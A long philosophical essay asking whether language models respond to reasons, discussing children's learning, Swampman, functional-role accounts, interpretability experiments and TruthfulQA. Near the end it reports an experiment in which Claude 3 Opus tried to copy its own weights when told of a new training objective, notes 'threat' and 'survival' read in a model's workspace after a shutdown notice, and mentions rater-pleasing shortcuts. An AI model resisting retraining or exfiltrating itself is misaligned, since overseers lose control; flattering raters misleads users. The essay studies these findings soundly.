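Since they wrote, the most advanced language models have also been trained with rewards for checkable results, which provide some correction that no writer supplied. This correction covers mathematics and programming much better than advice about guests. But people also receive more correction on some subjects than on others. Ben will never check most of what he believes about allergies, and Yiu and colleagues cite evidence that young children accept what others tell them until something directly contradicts it. The difference between people and models is real, but it varies by subject and by how a particular model learned.

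Ben also gets hungry, gets hurt, and depends on people he loves. Objectors argue that nothing can count for or against an action unless the one who acts has something at stake, and that a model has nothing at stake. Some reasons clearly do depend on the agent's own needs, as Ben's reason to eat depends on his hunger. But Ruth's reason for leaving out the walnuts is Daniel's health, not her own, and a mathematician can see that a step in a proof is invalid without caring how the proof turns out. The argument works better against the second half of reasons-responsiveness, turning a recognised reason into a choice. Ruth acts on Daniel's allergy because she cares about him. A critic can fairly ask what takes the place of caring in a model, although one possible answer is a trained tendency to warn people of dangers.

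The third difference is that children go looking for evidence. Yiu and colleagues describe experiments with a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain blocks on it. In some versions a single block is enough, and in others it takes a combination. Four-year-olds who were free to play with the machine worked out which blocks were "blickets" and used them to turn it on. The researchers then described the children's trials to ChatGPT and two Google models, PaLM and LaMDA, and asked about the blocks, but the models did not work out the general principle.

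The models had the children's data, so they failed here because they didn't draw the right inference, not because they couldn't explore. A child may still learn more from trials she chose herself, because they answer the question she had. Some models also cited the team's published papers on blickets as the source of their answers, which shows how hard it is to give a language model a problem nobody has written about.

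### Drawing a circle with a teapot

In Yiu and colleagues' best-known test, participants had to achieve a goal without the usual tool, such as drawing a circle without a compass. They could choose a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom, or a stove. Most people associate the ruler with a compass, but the teapot is the one they could trace to draw a circle. In a separate task, participants only had to say which object went best with the compass, and there the ruler was correct.

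On this second task, GPT-4 scored 83.3%, about the same as adults at 84.9%. On the task that required a new use for an object, 42 children aged three to seven scored 85.2% and 30 adults scored 95.7%, while GPT-4 scored 75.9% and an earlier version of Claude 58.2%. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, scored 8.9%, well below the 33% or so expected from guessing, so it must have favored wrong answers. The proxy version of the objection would predict this, since the ruler is the object that usually appears alongside compasses in text.

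These results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) wrote twenty new problems of the same kind, each with two tempting but useless objects instead of one. They tested GPT-4o both with an ordinary question and with an instruction to assess each object before choosing. A harder version had nine objects to choose from.

| Test | Children | Adults | Best model |
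|---|---|---|---|
| Yiu and colleagues, three objects | 85.2% | 95.7% | 75.9% (GPT-4) |
| Gjerde and colleagues, four objects | not tested | 88.2% | 86.0% (GPT-4o, assessing each object) |
| Gjerde and colleagues, nine objects | not tested | 79.1% | 71.0% (GPT-4o, ordinary question) |

When GPT-4o assessed each of four objects, its score did not differ significantly from adults' scores. It did worse than adults with nine objects, but nobody instructed it to assess each one in that test.

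The written answers are more informative than the totals. In one problem, the best object for carrying water without a glass was a swimming cap. GPT-3.5 chose it in one answer out of ten, and once objected that a swimming cap is designed to keep water out. GPT-4o chose it every time, because a waterproof cap turned upside down will also keep water in. Both answers relied on the cap being waterproof, but only GPT-4o applied that property to the new purpose. Both models failed when they had to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife, choosing a peeler. 80% of people chose a ruler, which is too blunt for most cutting but thin and stiff enough for a cucumber. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to learn that a ruler would work without handling such objects.

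They also question what Yiu and colleagues concluded from the earlier gap. GPT-4 scored 9.3 percentage points below the children, but the children scored 10.5 points below the adults, and nobody infers from this that children cannot find new uses for things. Cappelen and Dever point out more generally that poor performance is weak evidence that a capacity is missing. We don't doubt that children think, even though they give bizarre answers and invent facts.

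Choosing a teapot from a list still differs from making a tool that nobody has mentioned. Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Lomekwi*, tested this in a game with several locked doors. Examining a door produces a random key and a fragment of material. A player can collect keys until she has them all, or she can combine the right two kinds of fragment into a machine that produces any key on demand. Nothing forces her to build the machine. With ten doors, collecting and using all the keys takes about 39 actions on average, and players had 47. The researchers split the chance of success, *S*, into parts:

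$$S = C \times R \times E + G$$

*C* is the chance of holding the right fragments at some point, *R* is the chance of then building the machine, *E* is the chance of winning once it is built, and *G* is the chance of winning without it. Each model played 180 games. Larger models generally won more often, but they did not always build the machine more often. Claude Opus 4.8 built it less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 because its *R* was lower. Larger models tended to hold the right fragments without combining them.

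Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues call *R* "recognition", but it measures only whether a player built the machine. A player who saw that it could be built but judged that collecting keys was safer would get the same score as one who never saw it. In some versions of the game, collecting keys does take fewer actions on average. The result is therefore good evidence that greater ability does not automatically make a player more inclined to invent tools, but weaker evidence about what the models failed to notice.

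None of this shows that people must be able to invent things to respond to reasons. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues cite research showing that children can use a tool after a demonstration years before they can invent an equivalent one. Most adults invent few tools. Ruth has never discovered an allergy that doctors did not know about, but she still leaves out the walnuts for Daniel's sake.

### Does a system's history matter at all?

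These comparisons assume that a system's past matters to whether it responds to reasons now. Donald Davidson tested a similar assumption about thought in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). He imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby, destroying his body and, by coincidence, turning the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman leaves the swamp, appears to recognise Davidson's friends, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell him from Davidson.

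According to Davidson, Swampman cannot recognise the friends, because he has never met them. Nor can he mean *house* when he makes that sound, because he never learned it in the circumstances that would give it this meaning. Davidson doubts that Swampman has any thoughts. Many philosophers draw the opposite conclusion. If a guest told Swampman about a walnut allergy, he would leave out the walnuts, and he would put them back if he learned that the guest had been joking. It therefore seems odd to deny that he responded to the allergy.

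Neither judgement supports the origin version of the objection. If Swampman responds to reasons from the moment he appears, history makes no difference, so it cannot matter that a model learned from human text. If he does not, it is because he has no history of learning, whereas a language model has a long one. The critic would then have to explain why learning from texts is the wrong kind of history. Davidson's remark about the word "house" suggests one explanation, which is that children learn words in the presence of the things they name. But that objection is about contact with the world, and it would apply equally to a model that had learned from texts no one wrote.

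Fischer and Ravizza also give history a role, but a different one. Suppose a scientist secretly replaces Ruth's way of making decisions with another that recognises reasons just as well. They would deny that she is responsible for what she does next, because the new mechanism is not yet her own. To make it hers, she has to *take responsibility* for it. This means she has to see that her choices affect the world, accept that other people may fairly praise or blame her for how she uses this power, and base both views on evidence in an appropriate way. The last condition rules out a case where the scientist implants the views as well.

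Children usually come to meet this condition through their upbringing. Parents treat a child as responsible before he fully is, and he learns from their reactions that his choices affect people and that they hold him accountable for those effects. Ben's sense of responsibility comes from Ruth's training, and Fischer and Ravizza would count it as his own.

A chatbot may write "Sorry, that was my mistake" because post-training rewarded sentences like that one. This would not show that it had taken responsibility. To do that, it would need to see itself as the source of the mistake, based on evidence of what it did and what resulted. Researchers could look for this by checking whether a model apologises only for its own errors or for any error a user mentions.

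But ownership is a condition on responsibility, and Fischer and Ravizza treat it separately from responsiveness. The mechanism the scientist gave Ruth responds to reasons before she makes it her own. So even if every language model fails the ownership condition, some could still respond to reasons. The origin version may be most defensible as the claim that a model deserves no credit for its good answers, which leaves open what those answers depend on.

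The comparison with children therefore removes one argument against models without supplying an argument for them. A system can get all its first habits of reasoning from others and still come to respond to reasons itself, because people do. But the comparison doesn't show that any model has got as far as Ben had when he stopped himself over the next doughnut. A chatbot can criticise its own answer if a user asks it to, but its weights usually stay the same afterwards, so the correction may be gone in the next conversation. A well-phrased criticism isn't conclusive either, since the training texts contain plenty of them. It would count in a model's favour to show that its criticisms depend on whether the answer was wrong, and that it then changes the answer for that reason.

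## Is it enough that something in the model does the work of a reason?

When Ben stops himself from refusing Daniel a doughnut, something in his head has connected the food in front of him with what makes Daniel ill. Ruth's praise and correction produced that connection, but it counts as a response to a reason because of the role it plays. Defenders of language models can say the same about the models. This is the *functional-role reply* to the objection.

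According to this reply, a state of a system is a response to a reason if a consideration produces it, it combines with other states to yield conclusions, it guides what the system says or does, and it gives way to *defeaters*, which are further facts that remove or outweigh the support. It doesn't matter whether evolution, a parent or next-token prediction put the state there.

Suppose a host tells a chatbot she has bought a cake topped with chopped almonds, and asks whether Maya, who is allergic to almonds, can have a slice. The chatbot advises against it. The host then says she misread the label and the topping is toasted oats. The chatbot now says Maya can have the cake, as long as nothing else in it contains almonds. The almonds led to the warning only in combination with Maya's allergy, and the chatbot dropped the warning when the host corrected her mistake about the topping.

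A chatbot that backed down whenever someone objected would have done the same, so the host should also try a correction that doesn't affect the reason for the warning. If she writes that she misread the label and the cake serves eight people instead of six, the chatbot should keep its warning. If she then finds that she was reading the label of a different cake, and hers has almonds after all, it should warn her again.

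### Inside the system or in its behaviour?

Philosophers disagree about where to look for something that does the work of a reason. *Functionalists* hold that a state is a belief because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. *Against Coercion* adopts the philosopher David Lewis's version, on which a belief is the physical state that fills that role, whether in a human brain, a Martian's or a computer. On this view, whether the chatbot responds to the almonds depends partly on its internal states.

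*Interpretationists* look at the whole system instead. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, says that beliefs, on this view, are like character traits. When we call Ruth conscientious, we describe a pattern in what she does without claiming anything about which part of her brain produces it. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, trace one form of the view to Lewis and Donald Davidson. On this form, a thing has a mind if we can make sense of it as rational and mostly right about the world.

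Daniel Dennett's form depends on prediction. We can predict what a thing will do from the laws of physics, or from what its designer built it to do. A third method, which Dennett calls the *intentional stance*, is to work out what the thing ought to believe and want, given its situation and history, and predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Dennett holds that if this method predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, and no other method is practical, then the system really has those beliefs and desires. A chess player has to use this method against a computer, for example by asking whether it wants her bishop.

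Dennett also warns against ascribing more to a system than we need to predict its behavior. A thermostat cannot tell rooms from anything else, so it believes only that "the something is too something", not that the room is too hot.

Frankish applied this method to ChatGPT 3.5. The chatbot told him that the novelist Balzac married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. When he asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, it said no. Frankish argues that we can predict such answers by treating the chatbot as having beliefs, but not from its physics or design. This example is rather weak evidence that the chatbot used its first answer to reach the second, since a system that said no to any surprising question would have given the same answer. Frankish concludes that even on this generous approach, language models have only a limited range of mental states and perform only one type of intentional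 action.

### A machine that looks up every reply

The best-known case against judging by behaviour alone comes from the philosopher Ned Block. As Millière and Buckner describe it, Block (1981) imagined a machine with a giant database of all possible exchanges. The machine looks up whatever a user types and returns the reply stored with it. It can hold an intelligent conversation about anything just by matching strings of characters.

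Nobody could build it, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of just twenty words. But it only has to be conceivable to be a problem for interpretationists, because its behaviour fits the intentional stance as well as Ruth's does.

The machine would give the right advice even if we varied Maya's allergy, the dish and the word "allergic" one at a time, because it has a separate entry for each message. So correct answers to every variation do not guarantee that anything in the system represents the allergy.

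The machine fails the functional-role test because its entries do not combine. Changing the entry for marzipan to "serve it" would not change the advice about almond biscuits, whereas if Ruth came to believe that Maya had outgrown her allergy, her advice about marzipan, biscuits and cake would all change, because a single belief had guided all of it. Functionalists can therefore deny that the machine responds to reasons. Dennett's followers must either accept that it has beliefs or add a condition about what goes on inside it. The origin version of the objection seems true of this machine, since whoever filled in the database had to work out every sensible reply in advance.

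Language models are not machines of this sort. Millière and Buckner report that the models memorise some passages word for word, but can memorise only a limited amount and also produce text that is not in their training data. A more careful sceptic says that models *interpolate*, meaning they do well on cases similar to many training examples and fail on other cases.

Grzankowski and colleagues discuss a riddle that illustrates such a failure. A father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who is about to operate on his son says "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024, models gave this answer even when the riddle stated that the mother had died in the crash, or that the surgeon was a man. These changes removed the support for the answer, but the models gave it anyway, so on these occasions nothing did the work of a reason. But people make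 similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, although the Ark was Noah's.

### What a model's history can rule out

Many critics think they can answer the functional-role reply without looking inside a model, because they already know how it came to behave as it does. Grzankowski and colleagues divide these arguments from causal history into two types.

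According to *superfluity* arguments, a model's history explains its behaviour so well that we don't need to mention a mind. For example, people normally say they are in pain because they are in pain, but a model's training on text full of such statements is enough to explain why it writes them. According to *exclusion* arguments, the wrong history rules out a mental explanation, however well it fits. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, for example, Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that models cannot understand language, because their training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Critics also make both kinds of argument from how a finished model works, for instance from the claim that it only multiplies matrices.

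A superfluity argument must meet two conditions to succeed. The first, *competition*, is that accepting the debunking explanation requires us to reject the mental one. The second, *better explanation*, is that the debunking explanation is the better of the two.

It is harder than it looks to show that two explanations of an action compete. A neuroscientist could in principle explain how Ruth's hand passed over the walnuts by describing only nerve cells and muscles, but few of us would conclude that Daniel's allergy was not her reason. Some philosophers think the two explanations do compete, because if the nerve cells are enough to move her hand, her reason seems to play no part in moving it. But this argument would apply to people as much as to models, so a critic who uses it only against models has to explain the difference.

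Explanations from training face the same difficulty. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that predicting the next token covers a huge variety of tasks, including logic problems like the one about the two tins. A model trained to do it could therefore learn logic or fail to learn it. *Against Coercion* goes further, arguing that if the most efficient way to predict text is to build an internal model of how the world works, then for a functionalist, that internal model is a thinking system. Even if that is the most efficient way, though, training need not find it.

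Critics who overlook this commit the redescription fallacy, but not every inference from a model's design is fallacious. Millière and Buckner point out that mathematicians can prove, before anyone trains a network of a certain type, that it cannot solve some problems without changes to its design or to how people run it. A critic who wants to show from the outset that models cannot respond to reasons needs such a proof, which the training objective alone does not provide.

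The condition of better explanation raises another problem. Critics usually appeal to simplicity, since an explanation without beliefs requires fewer assumptions. But simplicity is a reason to prefer one explanation only if both are otherwise equally good, and Grzankowski and colleagues argue that explanations based on training tell us much less. The claim that the chatbot is predicting tokens is true whether it withdraws or repeats its warning when the host mentions the oats. The hypothesis that it responds to the almonds predicts that it will withdraw the warning, so that hypothesis could turn out to be wrong.

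A critic may reply that the explanation from training does predict that models will do worse when someone rewords a problem. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this prediction comes from a different hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns. Training on text is consistent with that hypothesis and with its opposite.

The superfluity version of the objection therefore doesn't conflict with the claim that a model responds to reasons unless the critic names something else that the model relies on, such as the word "allergic" or a memorised answer. Naming it turns the objection into the proxy version, which experiments can test. Reports of pain are different because a model can write convincingly about pain without feeling any, whereas it is much harder to give correct advice about thousands of unfamiliar dishes if nothing in the model keeps track of what is in them.

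An exclusion argument has to show that a certain history is necessary and that models lack it, and both are hard to show. In reply to Bender and colleagues, Grzankowski and colleagues point out that later training rewards a model according to an estimate of what people prefer, so the model may well learn to represent what readers think. The origin version becomes an exclusion argument if it claims that nothing can acquire its own rationality by learning from what people wrote. Its defenders would then have to explain why learning this way prevents a model from having its own rationality, when learning from her parents didn't prevent Ruth from having hers.

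Grzankowski and colleagues conclude only that it can be legitimate to ascribe beliefs and desires to language models, as long as we understand these in an undemanding way. They list "rational deliberation", along with consciousness and moral agency, among the things that may demand much more and seem to require a richly integrated mind. So their argument gives more support to the claim that a model can believe Maya is allergic than to the claim that it can deliberate about what to serve her.

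### Information that a model has and information it uses

A hospital may have a file that records Daniel's walnut allergy, but if the cook never opens it, the file makes no difference to Daniel's lunch. We could find out whether the kitchen uses the file by changing "walnuts" to "eggs" and seeing whether the menu changes.

Researchers can do something similar with a language model. A probe can show that a model's internal activity contains certain information, but not that the model relies on it. To show that, researchers have to alter the activity and check whether the output changes to match. Millière and Buckner cite a study that erased the information about whether a noun was singular or plural. The model then became worse at choosing the right verb form, so it had been using that information.

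They also describe how such a test could identify a mistake. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and a probe of its activity detects "plural". If changing that representation to "singular" corrects the verb, the model probably went wrong because it had represented the subject as plural. Ruth makes a similar mistake when she confuses Daniel with his brother. She reasons sensibly from a false belief, and correcting that belief corrects what she does.

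The most famous experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Researchers trained a model on lists of moves such as "F5, D6, C3", without describing the rules or the board. They left a quarter of the possible games out of its training, and it learned to suggest legal moves even in those. From the model's activity, a probe classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

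Goldstein and Levinstein explain that this was not enough, because the activity might have contained only a record of the moves, from which the probe had learned to work out the board. So the researchers edited the activity to change the colour of a disc, and the model's suggested moves changed to fit the altered board. The model was using its information about the board, just as a kitchen that changed its menu in response to the file would be using the file.

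The position of the discs determines which moves are legal, so in this game it serves as a reason. But the experiment doesn't show how the model gets from the board to a move. Later research suggests that it relies on a large collection of separate and sometimes conflicting rules of thumb. This puts it somewhere between a player who understands the rules and Block's machine. The model uses a single representation of the board to suggest many different moves, which Block's machine could not do, but it has no simple general method for getting from the board to a move.

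In another experiment, a model learned a more general method. Researchers trained it to follow chains of assignments in short programs. For example, if *a* is 5, *b* is *a*, and *c* is *b*, then *c* is 5. The model first learned shortcuts that depended on particular content, and later developed a mechanism that worked whatever the variables and values were. The researchers confirmed through interventions that it used this mechanism. Following a chain of assignments requires a procedure that applies to any content, unlike completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat", which requires only an association between those words. Many philosophers think that such procedures distinguish inference from association.

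These two models were trained on specially prepared material. In models trained on ordinary text, Millière and Buckner report evidence of a general mechanism for *syllogisms*, which are arguments such as "all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal". But knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override this mechanism when a valid conclusion seems false. People also tend to reject valid arguments whose conclusions they find hard to believe. In both cases, something does the work of a reason but does not always determine the answer.

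In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its production-scale models. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Anthropic's researchers traced the intermediate steps between a prompt and the answer. When the model wrote poetry, it activated possible rhymes before writing the line that led to them. It used the same core features for a concept in English, French and Chinese. It answered multi-step factual questions by combining separately stored facts.

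When asked "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?", a model might get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have learned only that "Austin" follows "Dallas" and "capital". Researchers can test which it does by replacing the model's internal representation of Texas with its representation of California, while leaving the question unchanged. The model should then answer "Sacramento" if it goes through the intermediate step, but still answer "Austin" if it learned only the association.

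The Othello experiment tested only whether a state affects the output, while a swap of this kind also tests whether states combine with one another. The swap would still not show that the model gives up a conclusion when it should. To test that, researchers would have to make the swap in a case like the host's cake, where a later message removes the support for an earlier answer.

*Against Coercion* describes even stronger results from 2026, in which Gurnee and colleagues found an internal workspace, called J-space, in advanced Claude models. Routine grammar and association take place outside it, while difficult multi-step problems go through it, and its contents affect what the model plans and writes. According to *Against Coercion*, this "decisively" establishes that processes analogous to human deliberation determine a model's output.

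That is too strong. If the contents of the workspace affect the output, the model uses them, but deliberation also requires the model to weigh considerations and revise its conclusions. Some of the findings concern only presence. When the researchers introduced a notice that the model would soon be shut down, they could read words such as "threat" and "survival" in the workspace. To show that these ideas guided the model, they would have to change them and find that its behaviour changed in a way that made sense. (Whether the reasoning that a model writes out causes its answer is a separate empirical question.)

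### Do the norms of rationality apply to models?

If a state can do the work of a reason, it may also be open to criticism when it does that work badly. According to *Are language models rational?*, whether it is open to criticism depends on what the state is supposed to do.

A belief is supposed to be true. Ruth can imagine that she is the head chef of a French restaurant without making a mistake, even though it is false, but she would be mistaken to believe it. The states of a model that has only been pretrained are supposed to help predict text. If such a model had an inaccurate picture of the world that was simpler than an accurate one and predicted text better, that picture would serve its purpose. The paper therefore concludes that a pretrained model has no beliefs and is generally arational.

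Later training can change this. If developers reward a model for being truthful, its states gain the further function of being true and can then be beliefs. Pretraining might do the same if developers chose the text because it was true. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough, because a function depends on what something is meant to do.

A system with beliefs should not contradict itself. To extend this norm to degrees of belief, or *credences*, Hofweber and colleagues, who wrote the paper, define a model's credence in a claim *p* as

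$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Here *as(p)* is the total probability the model gives to replies such as "yes" when someone asks whether *p* is true, and *ds(p)* is the total for replies such as "no". Suppose someone asks a model whether marzipan contains almonds, and it gives a probability of 0.6 to agreeing, 0.2 to disagreeing, and 0.2 to avoiding the question. Its credence is then 0.6 divided by 0.8, or 0.75.

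They then use an argument by the philosopher James Joyce to explain why a model that aims at truth should have coherent credences. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 that marzipan contains almonds and 0.6 that it does not. These add up to 1.4, when they should add up to 1. We can measure how far the credences are from the truth by counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, squaring the difference between each credence and its claim's value, and adding the squares.

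| Credences | Inaccuracy if marzipan contains almonds | Inaccuracy if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The coherent credences in the second row are closer to the truth whether or not marzipan contains almonds. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate in every possible situation. So if a system's states are supposed to be true, incoherent credences are a fault by its own standards.

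This does not show that models respond to reasons, a question Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave aside. Someone can hold perfectly coherent beliefs while ignoring all the evidence, for instance by believing every doctor who diagnoses an allergy is lying.

They even deny that norms for changing beliefs in light of new evidence apply to current models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model that cannot perceive anything. This seems hasty, since they accept that people get evidence from communication as well as perception, and the host communicates with the chatbot when she tells it that the topping is oats.

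Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a related argument by the philosopher Grace Helton. She holds that you believe something only if you ought to give it up when faced with strong evidence against it, and that you ought to do this only if you are able to. A model might seem unable to change its mind because its weights stay the same during a conversation, but models also learn from what is in the prompt. For example, after a user gives the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi, a model often answers better when asked for Marie Curie's. The model loses such changes when the conversation ends, but Goldstein and Levinstein reply that people also forget many of their beliefs.

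Hofweber and colleagues also explain why it is hard to tell how rational a model is. We learn from a world that contains no contradictions, whereas a model learns from texts that contradict one another. A model that contradicts itself may therefore be irrational, or it may be matching its texts. To address this, they report a follow-up study that trained a new model on partly artificial text whose incoherence was controlled. The model's probabilities matched how incoherent the text was. They take this largely as a sign that rational norms are effective in models, but a system that merely predicted text would do the same. The study also found that current methods for changing a model's beliefs fall far short of how an ideally rational agent would change them.

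### Does the role leave out commitment and ownership?

Critics can accept all these experiments and still say that the functional-role reply leaves out part of what it is to respond to reasons. On their view, a state in the model might respond to the almonds and guide the advice even if no one stands behind that advice. Keshet similarly requires that a responsible agent be able to commit itself.

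Frankish's account of belief suggests what the reply might leave out. He thinks people have two types of belief. One is a basic type that other animals also have, and this is the type Dennett's method identifies. The other, which he thinks only people have, involves committing oneself to a claim in language. When Ruth announces that there will be no walnuts in her kitchen from now on, she adopts a policy that she can follow or break. A chatbot can write the same sentence and then recommend a walnut cake in the next conversation.

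Goldstein and Levinstein describe several features of current models that support this worry. Users set the models' goals, and each session starts without memory of earlier ones. A model's behaviour depends on pretraining, later training, and instructions from the developer and the user, and it isn't clear which takes priority. A small change in wording can make a model behave very differently. Goldstein and Levinstein think this may be the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires.

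They offer two possible replies. Perhaps each conversation involves a different agent with its own beliefs and goals, or perhaps a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation. The second reply would undermine the claim that the chatbot responded to the almonds, because if it withdrew its warning to please the host, it did so for the wrong reason. The first reply is more promising, because a response to a reason need not last. Someone with severe amnesia can leave out the walnuts today because Daniel is allergic, even if he forgets Daniel by tomorrow.

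Functionalists can also add commitment to the role. A system committed to a claim defends it against pressure that gives no new reason to drop it, applies it to other cases, and rejects claims that conflict with it. Researchers can test for all of this. A critic who says that even this would not be real commitment is now objecting that no role is enough, rather than that this one requires too little. She has to say what Ruth has that no role could capture. One answer is that Ruth's thoughts mean something to her, but that is an objection to functionalism in general.

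*Against Coercion* separates responding to reasons from the other parts of being an agent. On its account, an AI system is a full agent only if it preserves itself, starts actions on its own, remains psychologically continuous over time, has a stable personality, and is weakly responsive to reasons. Animals had to be able to act before they could reason, but a model can analyse reasons in text without starting anything itself. If this is right, much of what critics find missing in models is necessary for agency but not for responding to a reason.

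The paper credits current models with some responsiveness to reasons, partly because developers require them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these demands often conflict. No fixed rule settles how to be both honest and kind about a friend's mediocre novel. The paper also cites an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) with Claude 3 Opus. In one setting, the model tried to copy its own weights elsewhere in 35% to 80% of cases, compared with 0.5% when it had no information about a new training objective. Its behaviour clearly depended on that information, but the comparison doesn't show whether the model was responding to the threat to its goals or to a resemblance to stories about machines that resist their makers.

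*Against Coercion* also gives an argument against its own example of the novel. It criticizes training on people's ratings for rewarding answers that sound confident and match the raters' biases, so that models learn shortcuts to approval. A model may therefore praise the novel gently because bluntness would hurt the author, or because raters tend to prefer gentle answers. To find out which, the user could explain that the review is for a publisher and that the author will never see it. The author's feelings would then give the model no reason to be gentle.

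## What do models do where human writers are wrong or have no answer?

Most answers from a language model look the same whether the model copies human verdicts or responds to reasons. The two should lead to different answers on questions that most writers got wrong and on questions that nobody wrote about.

### Common mistakes and familiar answers

Many people wrongly believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and GPT-3's answer was that it may. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls this an *imitative falsehood*, a false answer that is likely given the training texts. GPT-3 also gave 14,812 as the answer to 1,241 × 123, which is 152,643, but that mistake was ordinary incompetence because it didn't reflect a popular belief. A larger model predicts its training texts better, so it should get better at multiplication but also repeat popular myths more often.

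To test whether language models repeat human errors, researchers wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The best version of GPT-3 gave truthful answers to 58% of them, compared with 94% for a person. "No comment" counted as truthful, and only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. The largest models were generally the least truthful. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave the answer "You smash a mirror", while the largest gave the answer that you get seven years of bad luck.

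The 58% figure does not measure how often GPT-3 repeated myths in general, because Lin and colleagues had dropped questions it consistently got right and then used that experience to write more of the kind it got wrong. The person could also look things up on the internet. The effect of size is better evidence. Larger models did worse on the myths but better on questions of the same form that did not involve misconceptions, so the form of the questions does not explain the worse results. We would expect this pattern from a system that, like the predictor in the almond cake example, learns to repeat writers' errors.

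Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) report in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that larger models no longer do worse than smaller ones, even if they have only been through pretraining. It is unclear whether this also holds when models write their own answers. Base models still score well below chat models with similar scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics. This suggests that post-training makes models substantially more truthful, as one would expect if the objection applies mainly to imitation.

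The reason base models improved is less obvious. Better predictors may recognise the kind of question that introduces an article debunking a myth, and continue as such an article would. The benchmark's questions and answers have also been online since 2021, so later models may have learned from them. Neither explanation requires a model to weigh the evidence for its answer.

Many of TruthfulQA's true answers can be identified without seeing the questions. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% this way on the original multiple-choice version. The benchmark's creators replaced that version with one that offers two answers, but *Judging by the Cover* describes a basic statistical classifier that still picks the true one 68.9% of the time without the question. It uses six features of the wording, such as length, hedging and whether the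 answer opens with a negation. In September 2026, that score was higher than those of 16 of the 18 models on one public leaderboard, although the leaderboard measures something different because those models saw the questions. Negation was the most useful clue, perhaps because the true answer to a question about a myth often begins with "no". The test is meant to separate truth from popular belief, but because wording also correlates with truth, a good score does not show which of them a model tracks.

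Correct human answers to one question can also mislead a model that is asked a different one. The models that called the surgeon the boy's mother, after the riddle had said that his mother was dead, gave the correct answer to the original riddle. Millière and Buckner describe similar failures in models that could solve advanced mathematical problems but got variations of the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers wrong. If the feathers weigh two kilograms, they are heavier, but the wording still suggests the familiar answer that the two weigh the same. A model that gives the familiar answer has followed the wording, so the proxy version of the objection is right in that case.

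### Outplaying the players

A model trained to copy people can sometimes outperform the best of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models to predict the next move in records of online chess games. Three models learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. None of them received the rules, the players' ratings or any reward for winning. The first two reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone they had learned from, but the third did not surpass the players in its training data.

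The first two models did this only at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest choices. If a model gives move *y* the probability *p*(*y*), then at temperature *τ* it plays that move with probability

$$p_\tau(y)=\frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{z}p(z)^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move about as often as its teachers would. Suppose that in one position, 40% of them find the best move and the rest split evenly among three blunders. In a second position, 30% find the best move, 50% make the same tempting blunder, and 20% make a different one. The table shows how often the model would find the best move.

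| Temperature | Teachers make different blunders | Most teachers make the same blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.6% |

At a temperature near zero, the model in effect plays the move most common among its teachers. If the teachers' mistakes are independent, they are spread across different moves and the best move is the most common, but if the teachers share a mistake, the model makes it more often than they do. Zhang and colleagues prove that in this idealised setting the model must give some extra weight to the most common moves to beat its best teacher, because at a temperature of 1 its results are only an average of its teachers' results.

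Their measurements fit this explanation. For the model trained on the weakest players, a very low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average but by more than 5 in some positions, as we would expect if the main benefit came from avoiding occasional blunders at decisive moments. They think the third model gained nothing because stronger players vary less in their moves. They found less variety in the games it learned from, at least in positions common enough to measure.

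The last column of the table also shows why voting would not have stopped GPT-3 from repeating the myths. Lin and colleagues collected its answers at a temperature of zero, where the model picks the most likely next word at each step, so if most people who write about knuckles believe the myth, GPT-3 repeats it.

An objector can accept the chess result and reply that many players had already found the good moves, so the model only filtered out their mistakes. Zhang and colleagues themselves say they have no evidence of new abstract reasoning, "just denoising of errors". Floridi and colleagues similarly suggest that a model may combine many approaches from its training texts, and they compare the result to a stack of paper, which is harder to tear than one sheet.

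However, after about fifteen moves, most positions appear only once in the records, so no group of players has voted on them. To benefit from a vote, the model has to match a new position with earlier ones that are similar in ways that matter for choosing a move. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's internal states reflect who is winning. Averaging explains why the blunders disappear, but not how the model works out which positions to average over.

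### Answers that no writer had

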